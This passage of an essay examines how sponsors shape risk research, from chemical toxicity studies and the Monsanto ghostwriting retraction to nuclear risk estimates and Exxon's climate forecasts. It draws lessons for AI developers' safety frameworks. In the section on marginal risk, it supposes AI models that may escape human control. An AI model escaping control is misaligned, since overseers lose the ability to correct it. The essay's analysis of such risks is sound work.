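Disputes over single chemicals attract attention because the results conflict, so they may exaggerate the usual gap between company-linked and other studies. Friedman and Friedman (2016), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Study Results*, examined a broader sample of 373 studies of human health hazards published in 17 journals in 2012. Each researcher judged the findings without seeing who funded the study. Of the 64 studies with financial ties to companies involved with the hazard, 44% found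 no harm, compared with 12% of the 130 with ties to government bodies that made policy or regulations on it. After adjustment, the odds of finding no harm were about four times as high for studies with company ties as for those without, and about nine times as high for studies with military ties. The military can also be responsible for the exposures it studies, so public funders can have a stake in the findings too.

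### What Good Laboratory Practice guarantees

Chemical companies answer such comparisons by pointing to Good Laboratory Practice, a set of legal rules for safety tests that followed a scandal in the 1970s. US investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories, had doctored data. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the affair cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the US. The FDA issued its rules in 1978 and the EPA issued its own in 1983, the year a court convicted three men from the laboratory.

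Under these rules a laboratory must write a protocol, train its staff, calibrate its equipment, keep the raw data and admit inspectors. An inspector can then trace a figure in the report back to the animal it came from, which makes fabrication much harder. Few university laboratories keep records to the same standard. Regulators care about such standards. In its reviews of bisphenol A, the FDA set aside seven of eight academic low-dose studies that had reported harm, for faults such as unclear methods, fewer than three doses or fewer than ten replicates. These standards are also part of why the EPA has defended its reliance on company studies of atrazine, many of them unpublished, as "scientifically more robust" than independent research, in the words of Scientific American's *EPA Relies on Industry-Backed Studies to Assess Health Risks*.

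The rules do not require a study to be able to detect the harm. A laboratory can comply while using an insensitive strain, an outdated test or a list of effects that omits the important one. Myers and colleagues criticise a later bisphenol A study by Tyl on these grounds, although it complied with the rules. Its mice responded to natural oestrogen only at very high doses, whereas more than 20 other papers had reported effects of very low doses of bisphenol A in the same strain. The prostates of its untreated males weighed over 70% more than other laboratories had found, which suggested that the staff had also weighed surrounding tissue. Several of these critics had produced the low-dose findings that regulators were discounting, so their reputations were at stake. Their point about the rules still holds, because the two studies with failed positive controls had also complied.

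The rules also do not prevent a sponsor from leaving a result unpublished, although the EU now keeps a register of safety studies that companies commission for food-related approvals. The nearest equivalent to these rules for AI would be an audit confirming that a developer ran its tests as described and kept the logs. Such an audit would be useful, but a test could pass it and still be too easy or too narrow to reveal a dangerous ability.

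### The glyphosate review of 2000

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of the safety of Roundup and glyphosate. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto, and they found no significant risk to human health. Other papers have cited the review more than 1,200 times. Regulators including the EPA used it in assessments that supported approval, according to *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025), an article from the agricultural news service DTN.

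In 2017, courts hearing lawsuits by people with cancer unsealed internal Monsanto emails. In one from 2015, a company scientist suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto staff write it and outside experts edit and sign it. The scientist recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. Williams's employer, New York Medical College, said after a quick inquiry that it had found no evidence of ghostwriting. The review was not retracted for another eight years.

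Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, retracted the glyphosate safety study in late November 2025. He wrote that its conclusions on cancer were "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies that existed at the time (U.S. Right to Know, *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*). Monsanto may also have paid the authors without their disclosing it, according to passages of the retraction notice reproduced by the nutrition scholar Nestle (2026). It was unclear which parts of the study company employees had written, and the only surviving author did not answer the editor's questions. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

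Sixty-six scientists have demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, point out that the editor identified no scientific error or proven fraud. They write that Monsanto could not share the omitted studies because they belonged to its competitors, and that the review had disclosed the omission. Regulators who later saw all the studies reached similar conclusions. EFSA said in 2017 that any ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, because the agency examines the original studies.

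The last argument is the best, and it means the retraction is poor evidence that glyphosate is dangerous. Some of the other support is less independent than it looks. Borgert and colleagues cite later reviews as confirmation, but Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial, was the lead author of one, and Williams led another. Ten of the 66 declared employment, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate or parties with an interest in it.

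The defence of the omitted studies also implies that Monsanto's property rights decided which unpublished evidence the authors could see. The company therefore shaped the review even if its staff wrote none of the text. If Monsanto staff did draft it, readers mistook a company's assessment of its own product for that of three outsiders, and so lost the chance to discount it, whether or not it was correct.

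### Company hands on the workplace limit

Companies have also helped choose the acceptable level of exposure. Since 1946 a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists has published threshold limit values, concentrations in workplace air at which nearly all workers should be safe day after day. The conference is a private, voluntary body despite its name. In 1970 Congress passed a law that turned almost all of the 1968 list into enforceable federal limits, and many other countries copied the committee's values.

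The committee had little information except what companies told it. The US government had no general regulation of workplace hazards until 1971 and spent almost nothing on occupational health research. Herbert Stokinger, the committee's chairman, wrote in 1969 that industry had "sole responsibility to develop data on its own products". In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the published justification for each limit. Unpublished company communications had been important for 104 of fewer than 600 substances, and were the only evidence for 15 of those. Castleman and Ziem asked the companies and the conference for the documents and searched the surviving files, but they found written copies of far fewer than half of the communications, and some of the information had come by telephone.

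In one case where a company did produce its report, the committee had described a DuPont test on six rats as causing no deaths. The report showed that all six had shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem could not establish whether DuPont had told the committee this. An internal DuPont memo from 1966, printed in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994), called it "particularly important" to supply data where the company thought a limit was too low. As with the antidepressant trials, a selection of accurate data could still be slanted.

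From the early 1970s, company staff did some of the drafting. Theodore Torkelson of Dow and James Morgan of DuPont, who were officially consultants without a vote, took primary responsibility for the limits on many of their employers' products.

One example is vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. Torkelson's animal tests, published in 1961, found effects at 100 parts per million (ppm), and Torkelson recommended lowering the limit from 500 ppm to 50. When the committee proposed 50, about fifty company representatives met Stokinger in 1966 and argued that their experience suggested the figure was too low. Torkelson now advised waiting for more experience, and the committee put off the change. It lowered the limit to 200 ppm in 1971, the year Torkelson took charge of the substance. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that the gas had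 caused the same cancer in animals at 50 ppm. The federal regulator set a legal limit of 1 ppm that year. The industry met it and soon resumed growing. The committee set its own limit at 5 ppm in 1977.

Limits could also go up. In early 1968 the committee was considering a stricter limit for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. On 1 April a DuPont hygienist reported, apparently by telephone, that workers breathing more than the existing limit had urine lead levels not much above the high end of normal. The committee met over the next two days and raised the limit by a third.

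Castleman and Ziem chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often company influence changed a limit. Stokinger maintained in 1988 that nobody had suffered serious harm from exposure within the limits in more than forty years. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) tested such claims using the studies in the committee's own references that gave both the exposure and the number of people affected. Among workers and volunteers exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had suffered some adverse effect. Much of this was irritation of the eyes, nose or throat, which Stokinger might not have called serious. Many of the groups were also small, and researchers may have chosen workplaces where workers were already complaining.

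Roach and Rappaport found that how far an exposure was above or below its limit had almost no relation to the share of people affected (r² = 0.005, where 1 would be a perfect match). The limits correlated with the concentrations measured in the same studies, moderately in the 1976 list (r² = 0.26) and strongly in the 1986 one (r² = 0.61). The two concluded that the committee had in effect adopted levels that industry was already achieving. This is plausible but not certain, since employers probably keep the more toxic chemicals at lower concentrations anyway, which would produce some correlation by itself.

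It is legitimate to consider cost when setting a limit, and in 1948 the conference acknowledged that its limits balanced health against cost to industry. But it defined them as levels believed safe for nearly all workers, so a user would mistake a judgement about acceptable risk for an estimate of risk. Norway's authorities separate the two, regarding writing up the evidence on a chemical as ideally a scientific task and choosing the limit as a political one.

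### A safe dose for untested chemicals

The threshold of toxicological concern is a dose below which regulators presume that a chemical needs no testing of its own. Two authors of the retracted glyphosate review, Munro and Kroes, did much to develop it. In 1996 Munro and three colleagues collected the highest harmless doses from animal studies of 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals by structure into three classes. Within each class they found the dose that separated the most toxic 5% of chemicals from the rest. They divided it by 100 for safety and multiplied by a body weight of 60 kg. For the class with the most worrying structures, the result was:

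0.15 mg per kg per day ÷ 100 × 60 kg = 0.09 mg per person per day

An untested chemical in this class is considered a low concern if people take in less than the threshold. By design, the starting dose is too high for about one chemical in twenty, and the factor of 100 has to cover those. Some groups of substances, such as potent carcinogens, need a much lower threshold or are excluded from the method.

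The dispute is partly about who decided that this was good enough. The European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a body funded by food and chemical companies, convened the expert group under Kroes that turned the thresholds into a step-by-step procedure in 2004. When EFSA set up a working group on the method, the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe objected in 2011 that most of its members had industry links or had helped to develop or promote the approach. Members who had done the latter would be judging their own work. Such conflicts were difficult for EFSA to avoid because people who know a specialised method well have often worked on it, and industry funds much of that work in toxicology.

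EFSA endorsed the method in 2012 as a screening tool, but not for products, such as pesticides, whose makers must by law submit toxicity data. Supporters argue that laboratories could never test every trace substance in food and that trying would use enormous numbers of animals. The companies that make or use those substances also save the cost of testing. Because the data set and formula are public, critics can recalculate the threshold with a stricter percentile or a larger safety factor. They can't do this for a workplace limit based on a letter from Dow that has since been lost.

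## What does the record of nuclear, oil and gas research show?

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, began research on acceptable risk as a subject in its own right. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and led Atomics International, a reactor builder, before becoming dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, Starr asked, "How safe is safe enough?" As Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Starr thought nuclear experts' caution had created a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs", and he hoped to win the public over by quantifying and comparing the risks and benefits of all technologies.

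### Acceptable risk from accident records

Starr assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, an analyst can use accident records to work out how much risk is acceptable, without asking people what they would accept. For each activity, Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure. He estimated the benefit in dollars from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes.

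For a similar benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from ones they could hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as valuable.

Nuclear power belonged with the involuntary risks, which had the stricter limit. Starr attributed about four deaths a year to each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, treated those deaths as a risk society had accepted in exchange for electricity, and used that rate as the standard for reactors. By that standard, a hundred reactors of the same size could kill 400 people a year and still be acceptable. Nuclear power passed easily, because in Starr's calculations it was safer than almost any other technology. The British authority that certified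 Concorde also started from the prevailing accident rate, but it was choosing a limit itself, while Starr presented his as one that society had already chosen.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested that premise by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable from each. The members thought most of the current risks were too high. They also saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an optimal balance. But the levels of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefits, so Starr was probably right that people will accept more risk in return for more benefit.

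Seventy-six civic-minded volunteers can't represent a country, and someone who says in a survey that driving is too dangerous may still refuse to pay for a safer car. But accident records have a worse problem as a guide to consent, because they show only what people put up with. A family living downwind of a coal plant may have had no say in the matter. An AI company that judges a model by its marginal risk over competitors' models makes a similar assumption to Starr's, since it treats the risk from those models as already accepted.

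### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 one of its laboratories estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but it could not calculate how likely such an accident was. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the figures for years, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the commission, called the study an "albatross around our necks".

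An update in the mid-1960s produced worse results because reactors had grown. The commission hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident, but the contractor had little operating data and could only set an upper limit of one per 500 reactor-years. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow two a year. A second attempt gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, which the commission's own staff considered useless. The commission did not publish the update. Many failed antidepressant trials also went unpublished.

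Around 1969 the commission's advisers began to worry that a reactor might fail to shut down when something went wrong. The reactor maker General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The lowest of the experts' figures is about 40 billion times General Electric's. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the commission, called the company's figure "nonsense". All four reactor makers maintained that the event was not credible, and no operating record could have quickly proved them wrong. Wellock notes that confirming even odds of one in ten million would take generations of experience.

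In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to direct a new study. The commission's general manager hoped its results would "bury" those of the 1957 study. The new study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Most of the work was done at the commission's headquarters, and a commission employee ran the project day to day.

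Rasmussen's team drew an event tree for each initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, to trace what would happen as each safety system worked or failed. They used fault trees to calculate the chance that a system would fail, based on records of pumps, valves and human error. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core melts about once in ten million years:

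1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

But if a fire in shared cables also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, a meltdown becomes about eleven times as likely. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts thought of the fire.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), named after the new agency that had taken over the regulatory work, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The most likely result of a melt was less than one death. Its executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other ways to die:

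| Cause | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

According to the same summary, the reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in one accident as a meteorite was.

The reactor figure in the last row of the table came from a model, while the other rows came from records of actual deaths. The charts that compared reactors with fires, air crashes and earthquakes also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause 170 extra cancers a year among the ten million people exposed. If that rate lasted thirty years, the total would be about 5,100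 cancers, though the team expected the rate to decline.

The team explained in a footnote that it had no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other accidents. This is a fair reason, but leaving out long-term effects favored reactors over the other hazards in the comparison, because radiation does much of its harm slowly and an air crash does not. Where the team did report the cancers, it compared them with the 17,000 that the exposed population would normally suffer each year, which made 170 look small.

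Rasmussen's team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, and that "a broader segment of society" should decide. The agency went further in its press release, praising an "objective and meaningful estimate" and saying that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

### The Lewis review and the regulator's retreat

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the agency, complained about the summary in particular. In 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, others had defended it, and one worked for the electricity industry's research institute.

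In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities calculated by Rasmussen's team were too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated shared causes of failure, and the reviewers were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as it claimed. On the other hand, the team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, and it had used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation. The reviewers were certain only that the margins of error were much too narrow. The published margin on the probabilities was a factor of five in each direction.

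The review found the study "conscientious and honest" and its basic method sound, so it does not show that a sponsor with an interest in nuclear power obtained a low estimate. The reviewers objected most strongly to how the agency had handled criticism and presented the results. Outsiders found the calculations very hard to trace, and the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good objections to the draft. Lewis and colleagues also wrote that people had "misused" the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. Harold Lewis told the agency that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a summary.

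In January 1979 the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting these findings. The agency withdrew its endorsement of the summary, admitted that peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method, especially to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a decision.

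The damage to formal decisions was limited. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the agency's staff, circulated an internal survey that found only three uses of the study that needed to be reconsidered. However, most of the agency's letters that cited the study's results had not properly explained how uncertain those results were. The staff could not rule out that the study had improperly calmed concerns about particular safety problems.

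Ten weeks after the retraction, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Large American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978, so at the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was about 1.5%. One accident can't establish a rate, but it hardly supports such a low estimate. Rasmussen's team had also listed small leaks, minor disturbances and human error among the main contributors to risk, and Wellock credits the team with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident. The agency had made too little use of these findings, the most useful in the study, and had publicised the least reliable number. The reviewers had complained in 1978 that it was neglecting the findings.

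The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did better with the successor study. By its own account, it published a draft in February 1987, substantially changed the analysis and the text after criticism, and put a second version through two peer reviews.

### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

Journalists discovered in 2015 that Exxon's own staff had warned since the late 1970s that its products could cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every available warming projection that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had made or documented between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed.

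Most of Exxon's warming projections were accurate, and they were at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. The company's scientists correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable. A comparison of studies by funder, like those done for drugs and bisphenol A, would therefore have found little wrong with Exxon's research.

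However, according to Supran, quoted in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), the company publicly exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models, promoted the myth of global cooling and feigned ignorance about when, or whether, human-caused warming could be measured. ExxonMobil has maintained that such accusations are false.

The researchers had the company's forecasts, its public statements and the actual temperatures, so they did not have to infer bias from the sponsor's name, which is the usual difficulty with funding studies. But they could assess only the documents that had come to light. A mismatch between the forecasts and the public statements also cannot, alone, show who in the company had read which projection, or why executives chose the words they did. Nobody in 1980 could know how accurate the forecasts would prove, though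 the company could see that they agreed with academic work. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which helped to pay for the research, also had an interest in the subject, as a philanthropy that supports environmental causes.

The equivalent for an AI developer would be to estimate risk carefully in internal work but give the public a reassuring estimate. An expert who checked only the quality of the internal work would find it sound. Someone would have to compare the two estimates to notice the difference, and in Exxon's case that took more than three decades.

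### Costing a policy without its benefits

Oil companies also paid for research on whether climate policies were worth their cost. In *Weaponizing economics*, Franta (2021) traces the work of economic consultants whom the petroleum industry hired from the 1990s to the 2010s to estimate what proposed policies would cost the United States. Their models inflated the costs and left out the benefits of avoiding climate change. The results were often described to the public as independent.

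Leaving out a policy's benefits can matter more than any error in its costs. If a carbon tax cost the economy $100 billion and prevented $150 billion of damage, the country would gain $50 billion. A study that counted only the costs would report a loss of $100 billion, even if every number in it were right. Estimating costs alone is legitimate because governments need to know them, but the result is misleading when somebody uses it to decide whether the policy is worthwhile. An analysis of AI risk could mislead in a similar way if it counted the costs of a delay but not the benefits, or weighed the benefits of a release against only a few of the harms.

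Franta concludes that the consultants played a key role in undermining several major policies, including carbon pricing. Franta's documents are good evidence of who paid, what the models omitted and how the industry presented them, but weaker evidence of what Congress would have done without the consultants, because many senators had other reasons to oppose a carbon tax. Franta also studied consultants already known to work for the industry, so the history does not measure how much their results differed on average from other economists' results.

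Independent economists have also sometimes produced results that suited the industry. In *Is it economists' fault?*, which discusses Franta's work, the climate economist Gernot Wagner points out that critics have long said the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus's model produces carbon prices that are too low. A low estimate of the value of climate policy is therefore not by itself a sign of industry money, but leaving the benefits out altogether is harder to defend as a difference of scientific opinion.

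### How university energy centres write about gas

*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) looks for a funding effect in policy reports, most of which do not go through journal peer review. It covers 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Those at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received particularly large donations from oil and gas companies.

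The researchers extracted 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source and scored them with VADER, a program that uses a word list to rate text as positive or negative. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and as positively about gas as the industry's trade association did. Centres that depended less on such funding were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. The heavily funded centres also used more positive language in sentences that named their donors.

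Bordoff and Heal (2025) attacked the study in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*. Bordoff works at the Columbia centre, which gives him an obvious interest, but several of the objections are good ones. VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence and not its attitude to gas. It gave a strongly positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." Bordoff and Heal then had ChatGPT rate the attitude to gas in the same 1,556 passages from their centre's reports:

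| Rating | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

About a third of the passages were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers rather than sentences, and VADER rated nearly 80% of these scraps as positive. Removing them would lower the overall positive share only to about 62%, so they are not the main problem.

These faults show that VADER is a poor measure of how much a centre favours gas. They matter less when comparing centres, because VADER scored all of them. Bordoff and Heal used ChatGPT to re-score passages about gas from their own centre only, so their critique doesn't show whether the gap between centres would remain. It would have remained if ChatGPT had rated 10% of the other centres' passages as positive, but vanished if it had rated 24% as positive.

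Bordoff and Heal's objection to the choice of centres is more serious. Columbia's centre writes about wars, trade and energy security, while many of the centres in the comparison group concentrate on climate change and sustainability. Words such as "peace", "stability" and "growth" are common in writing about geopolitics, and they raise a VADER score whatever the author thinks of gas. The highest-scoring passage concerned oil markets and peace in the Middle East. One of their examples, Russia's cut in gas exports to Europe, supports the objection less well because it happened in 2022, after the period the study covered.

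The results for other fuels also fit the funding explanation poorly. In their shorter *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) note that centres with less fossil-fuel money were more positive about oil than heavily funded ones, although most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas. The less heavily funded centres were also more positive about gas than about wind.

Almond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence. Donations may have made the centres friendlier to gas, or companies may have given to centres that were already friendly, and even a perfect measure of tone could not show which. A better test would compare a centre's reports on the same topics before and after a large donation. It would compare the reports' conclusions as well as their tone, since an author can describe gas warmly and still recommend phasing it out.

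That test needs the date and size of each gift, which many centres do not publish. Only 23% of the reports that the Columbia, MIT and Stanford centres issued from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged any funding. Columbia's centre says it can spend its donations as it chooses, so a donor may have paid for part of a report without sponsoring it. Few researchers have studied fossil fuel funding. A later review of about 14,000 journal articles on conflicts of interest and research funding found seven that discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*.

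## How can a sponsor's interest shift a judgement of acceptable risk when no data are false?

The oil industry's consultants left out one side of the comparison. Even an analyst who counts both costs and benefits and uses accurate figures can reach the conclusion a sponsor wants by choosing how to value the benefits, whose losses to count and what to compare the risk with.

### A ninetyfold range from two choices

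Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system. With probability p the system causes a disaster with a loss of L, and otherwise it brings a gain of G. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G ÷ (G + L)

Let 1 stand for everything that people alive today have to lose. A disaster that killed everyone would then be a loss of 1, and a success that made everyone's life 10% better would be a gain of 0.1. The highest acceptable probability of disaster is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%.

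Another analyst might put the gain at 0.01, perhaps because a rival would soon release a similar system anyway. A third might put the loss at 10, to count people who would never be born.

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Highest acceptable probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |

The limit in the first row is about 91 times the limit in the last. If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was 2%, the release would be acceptable in the first row and unacceptable in the other three.

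Each choice is defensible, but some need more justification than they usually get. For example, if future people would also enjoy the gain, G should rise tenfold along with L, and the limit returns to 9.1%. Counting future people only in L makes sense if the disaster is permanent and the gain is temporary, such as having the system a few years sooner.

A personal stake can influence these choices without any intent to mislead. If the company succeeded, a founder's life might become 50% better, while in a disaster the founder would lose everything, like everyone else. That founder would break even at a 33% chance of disaster, and so might sincerely find a 5% risk tolerable.

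The formula also compares releasing the system now only with never releasing it. With a 5% risk, a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 1, release has an expected value of 0.045 and passes the test. If a year's delay would halve the risk and reduce the gain to 0.09, waiting would have an expected value of about 0.063. An analyst who never mentions the delay can correctly report that the benefits of release exceed the risks.

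### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses standard economic models to ask how large a risk of human extinction society should accept in return for faster growth, and he finds a similar spread. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling, however rich people become.

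In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". In the model, society should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

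With log utility, it reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.33

With a coefficient of 2, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, even with log utility.

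Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the start, after which growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction, with and without medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
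| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because their benefit, like the harm of extinction, is counted in years of life, which do not lose value as extra consumption does. They can reverse the effect of giving the future more weight. In a version of the model where AI brings infinite consumption at once and risk aversion is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

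Jones declared no conflict of interest and says the aim was to show how the answer varies, so the spread is not a sign of bias. But a sponsor's analyst could take the 57% from the table and cite the many economists who use log utility without making an error. An opponent could do the same with 1.9%. Jones finds it unappealing that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. The models may also accept too much risk in general, because they treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

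### Safer than the competition

A company that reports marginal risk also has to choose a baseline. Imagine that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% without AI, 1.5% with the models already on sale, and 1.6% once a new model is added. The new model's maker can truthfully report that the model adds 0.1 percentage points. AI companies have together added 0.6 points, but the company doesn't have to mention that figure.

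*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. It promises to do so only if the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer. In Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur "without this particular model". On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both stay below that threshold, because each could be used in place of the other.

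There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one model are burdensome and protect few people. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk.

But Williams and colleagues point out that a company would first need to know that the rival model is as capable as its own, which is difficult when companies struggle to assess their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model needed them. The company would also need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although developers keep some safeguards secret. Finally, it would need to establish that total risk would stay about the same. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. For other harms, total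 risk is even less likely to stay the same, because more people receive bad health advice if more models give it, and two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control carry nearly twice the risk of one.

Small concessions can also accumulate. If six companies in turn each accept 10% more risk than the one before, the sixth accepts 77% more than the original level. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They give no example of an AI company lowering its safeguards on these grounds, so this is still a prediction. Anthropic requires its board and oversight trust to approve such decisions, which provides one check.

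### Which questions, and which tests?

A sponsor can affect a field's conclusions by funding accurate research on questions that suit its interests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) calls this "industrial distraction". Coca-Cola funded research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Both links are real. A study by Facebook concluded that users were more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm was. An AI developer could similarly fund a lot of research on criminals who misuse models and very little on whether it releases models too quickly.

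Researchers can also test benefits and harms by different standards. In one study of how its platform affected well-being, Meta used a significance cut-off of 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. A collaboration that examined possible harms in the 2020 US election applied a stricter test by correcting for the number of outcomes it measured. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was significant before the correction (0.015) but not after it (0.076), though the corrected figure would have met the well-being study's cut-off.

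Using a lenient statistical cut-off for benefits but correcting for multiple tests on harms biases the comparison, even though such corrections are good practice and a lenient cut-off can be reasonable in exploratory work. An analysis of AI risk would have the same fault if it counted hoped-for medical cures as benefits but left out all undemonstrated harms.

### How tobacco companies worked on the standard of proof

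Tobacco companies tried to change the standard of proof for all research. After the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992, Philip Morris launched a campaign for "sound science", which included a coalition designed to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. Two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) analysed the internal company documents behind this account, and UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises their analysis.

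In Europe, Philip Morris promoted a code of "Good Epidemiology Practices", which the American chemical industry's trade association had first drafted. Under the company's version, policymakers were to disregard any relative risk below 2.0, meaning any exposure that less than doubled the chance of disease, according to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. A large European study later found that second-hand smoke raised the risk of lung cancer by 16% for smokers' spouses and 17% for people exposed at work. Policymakers following the rule would have disregarded both findings. Yet if 100,000 people in an exposed population would get a disease without the exposure, a 16% increase means 16,000 more cases.

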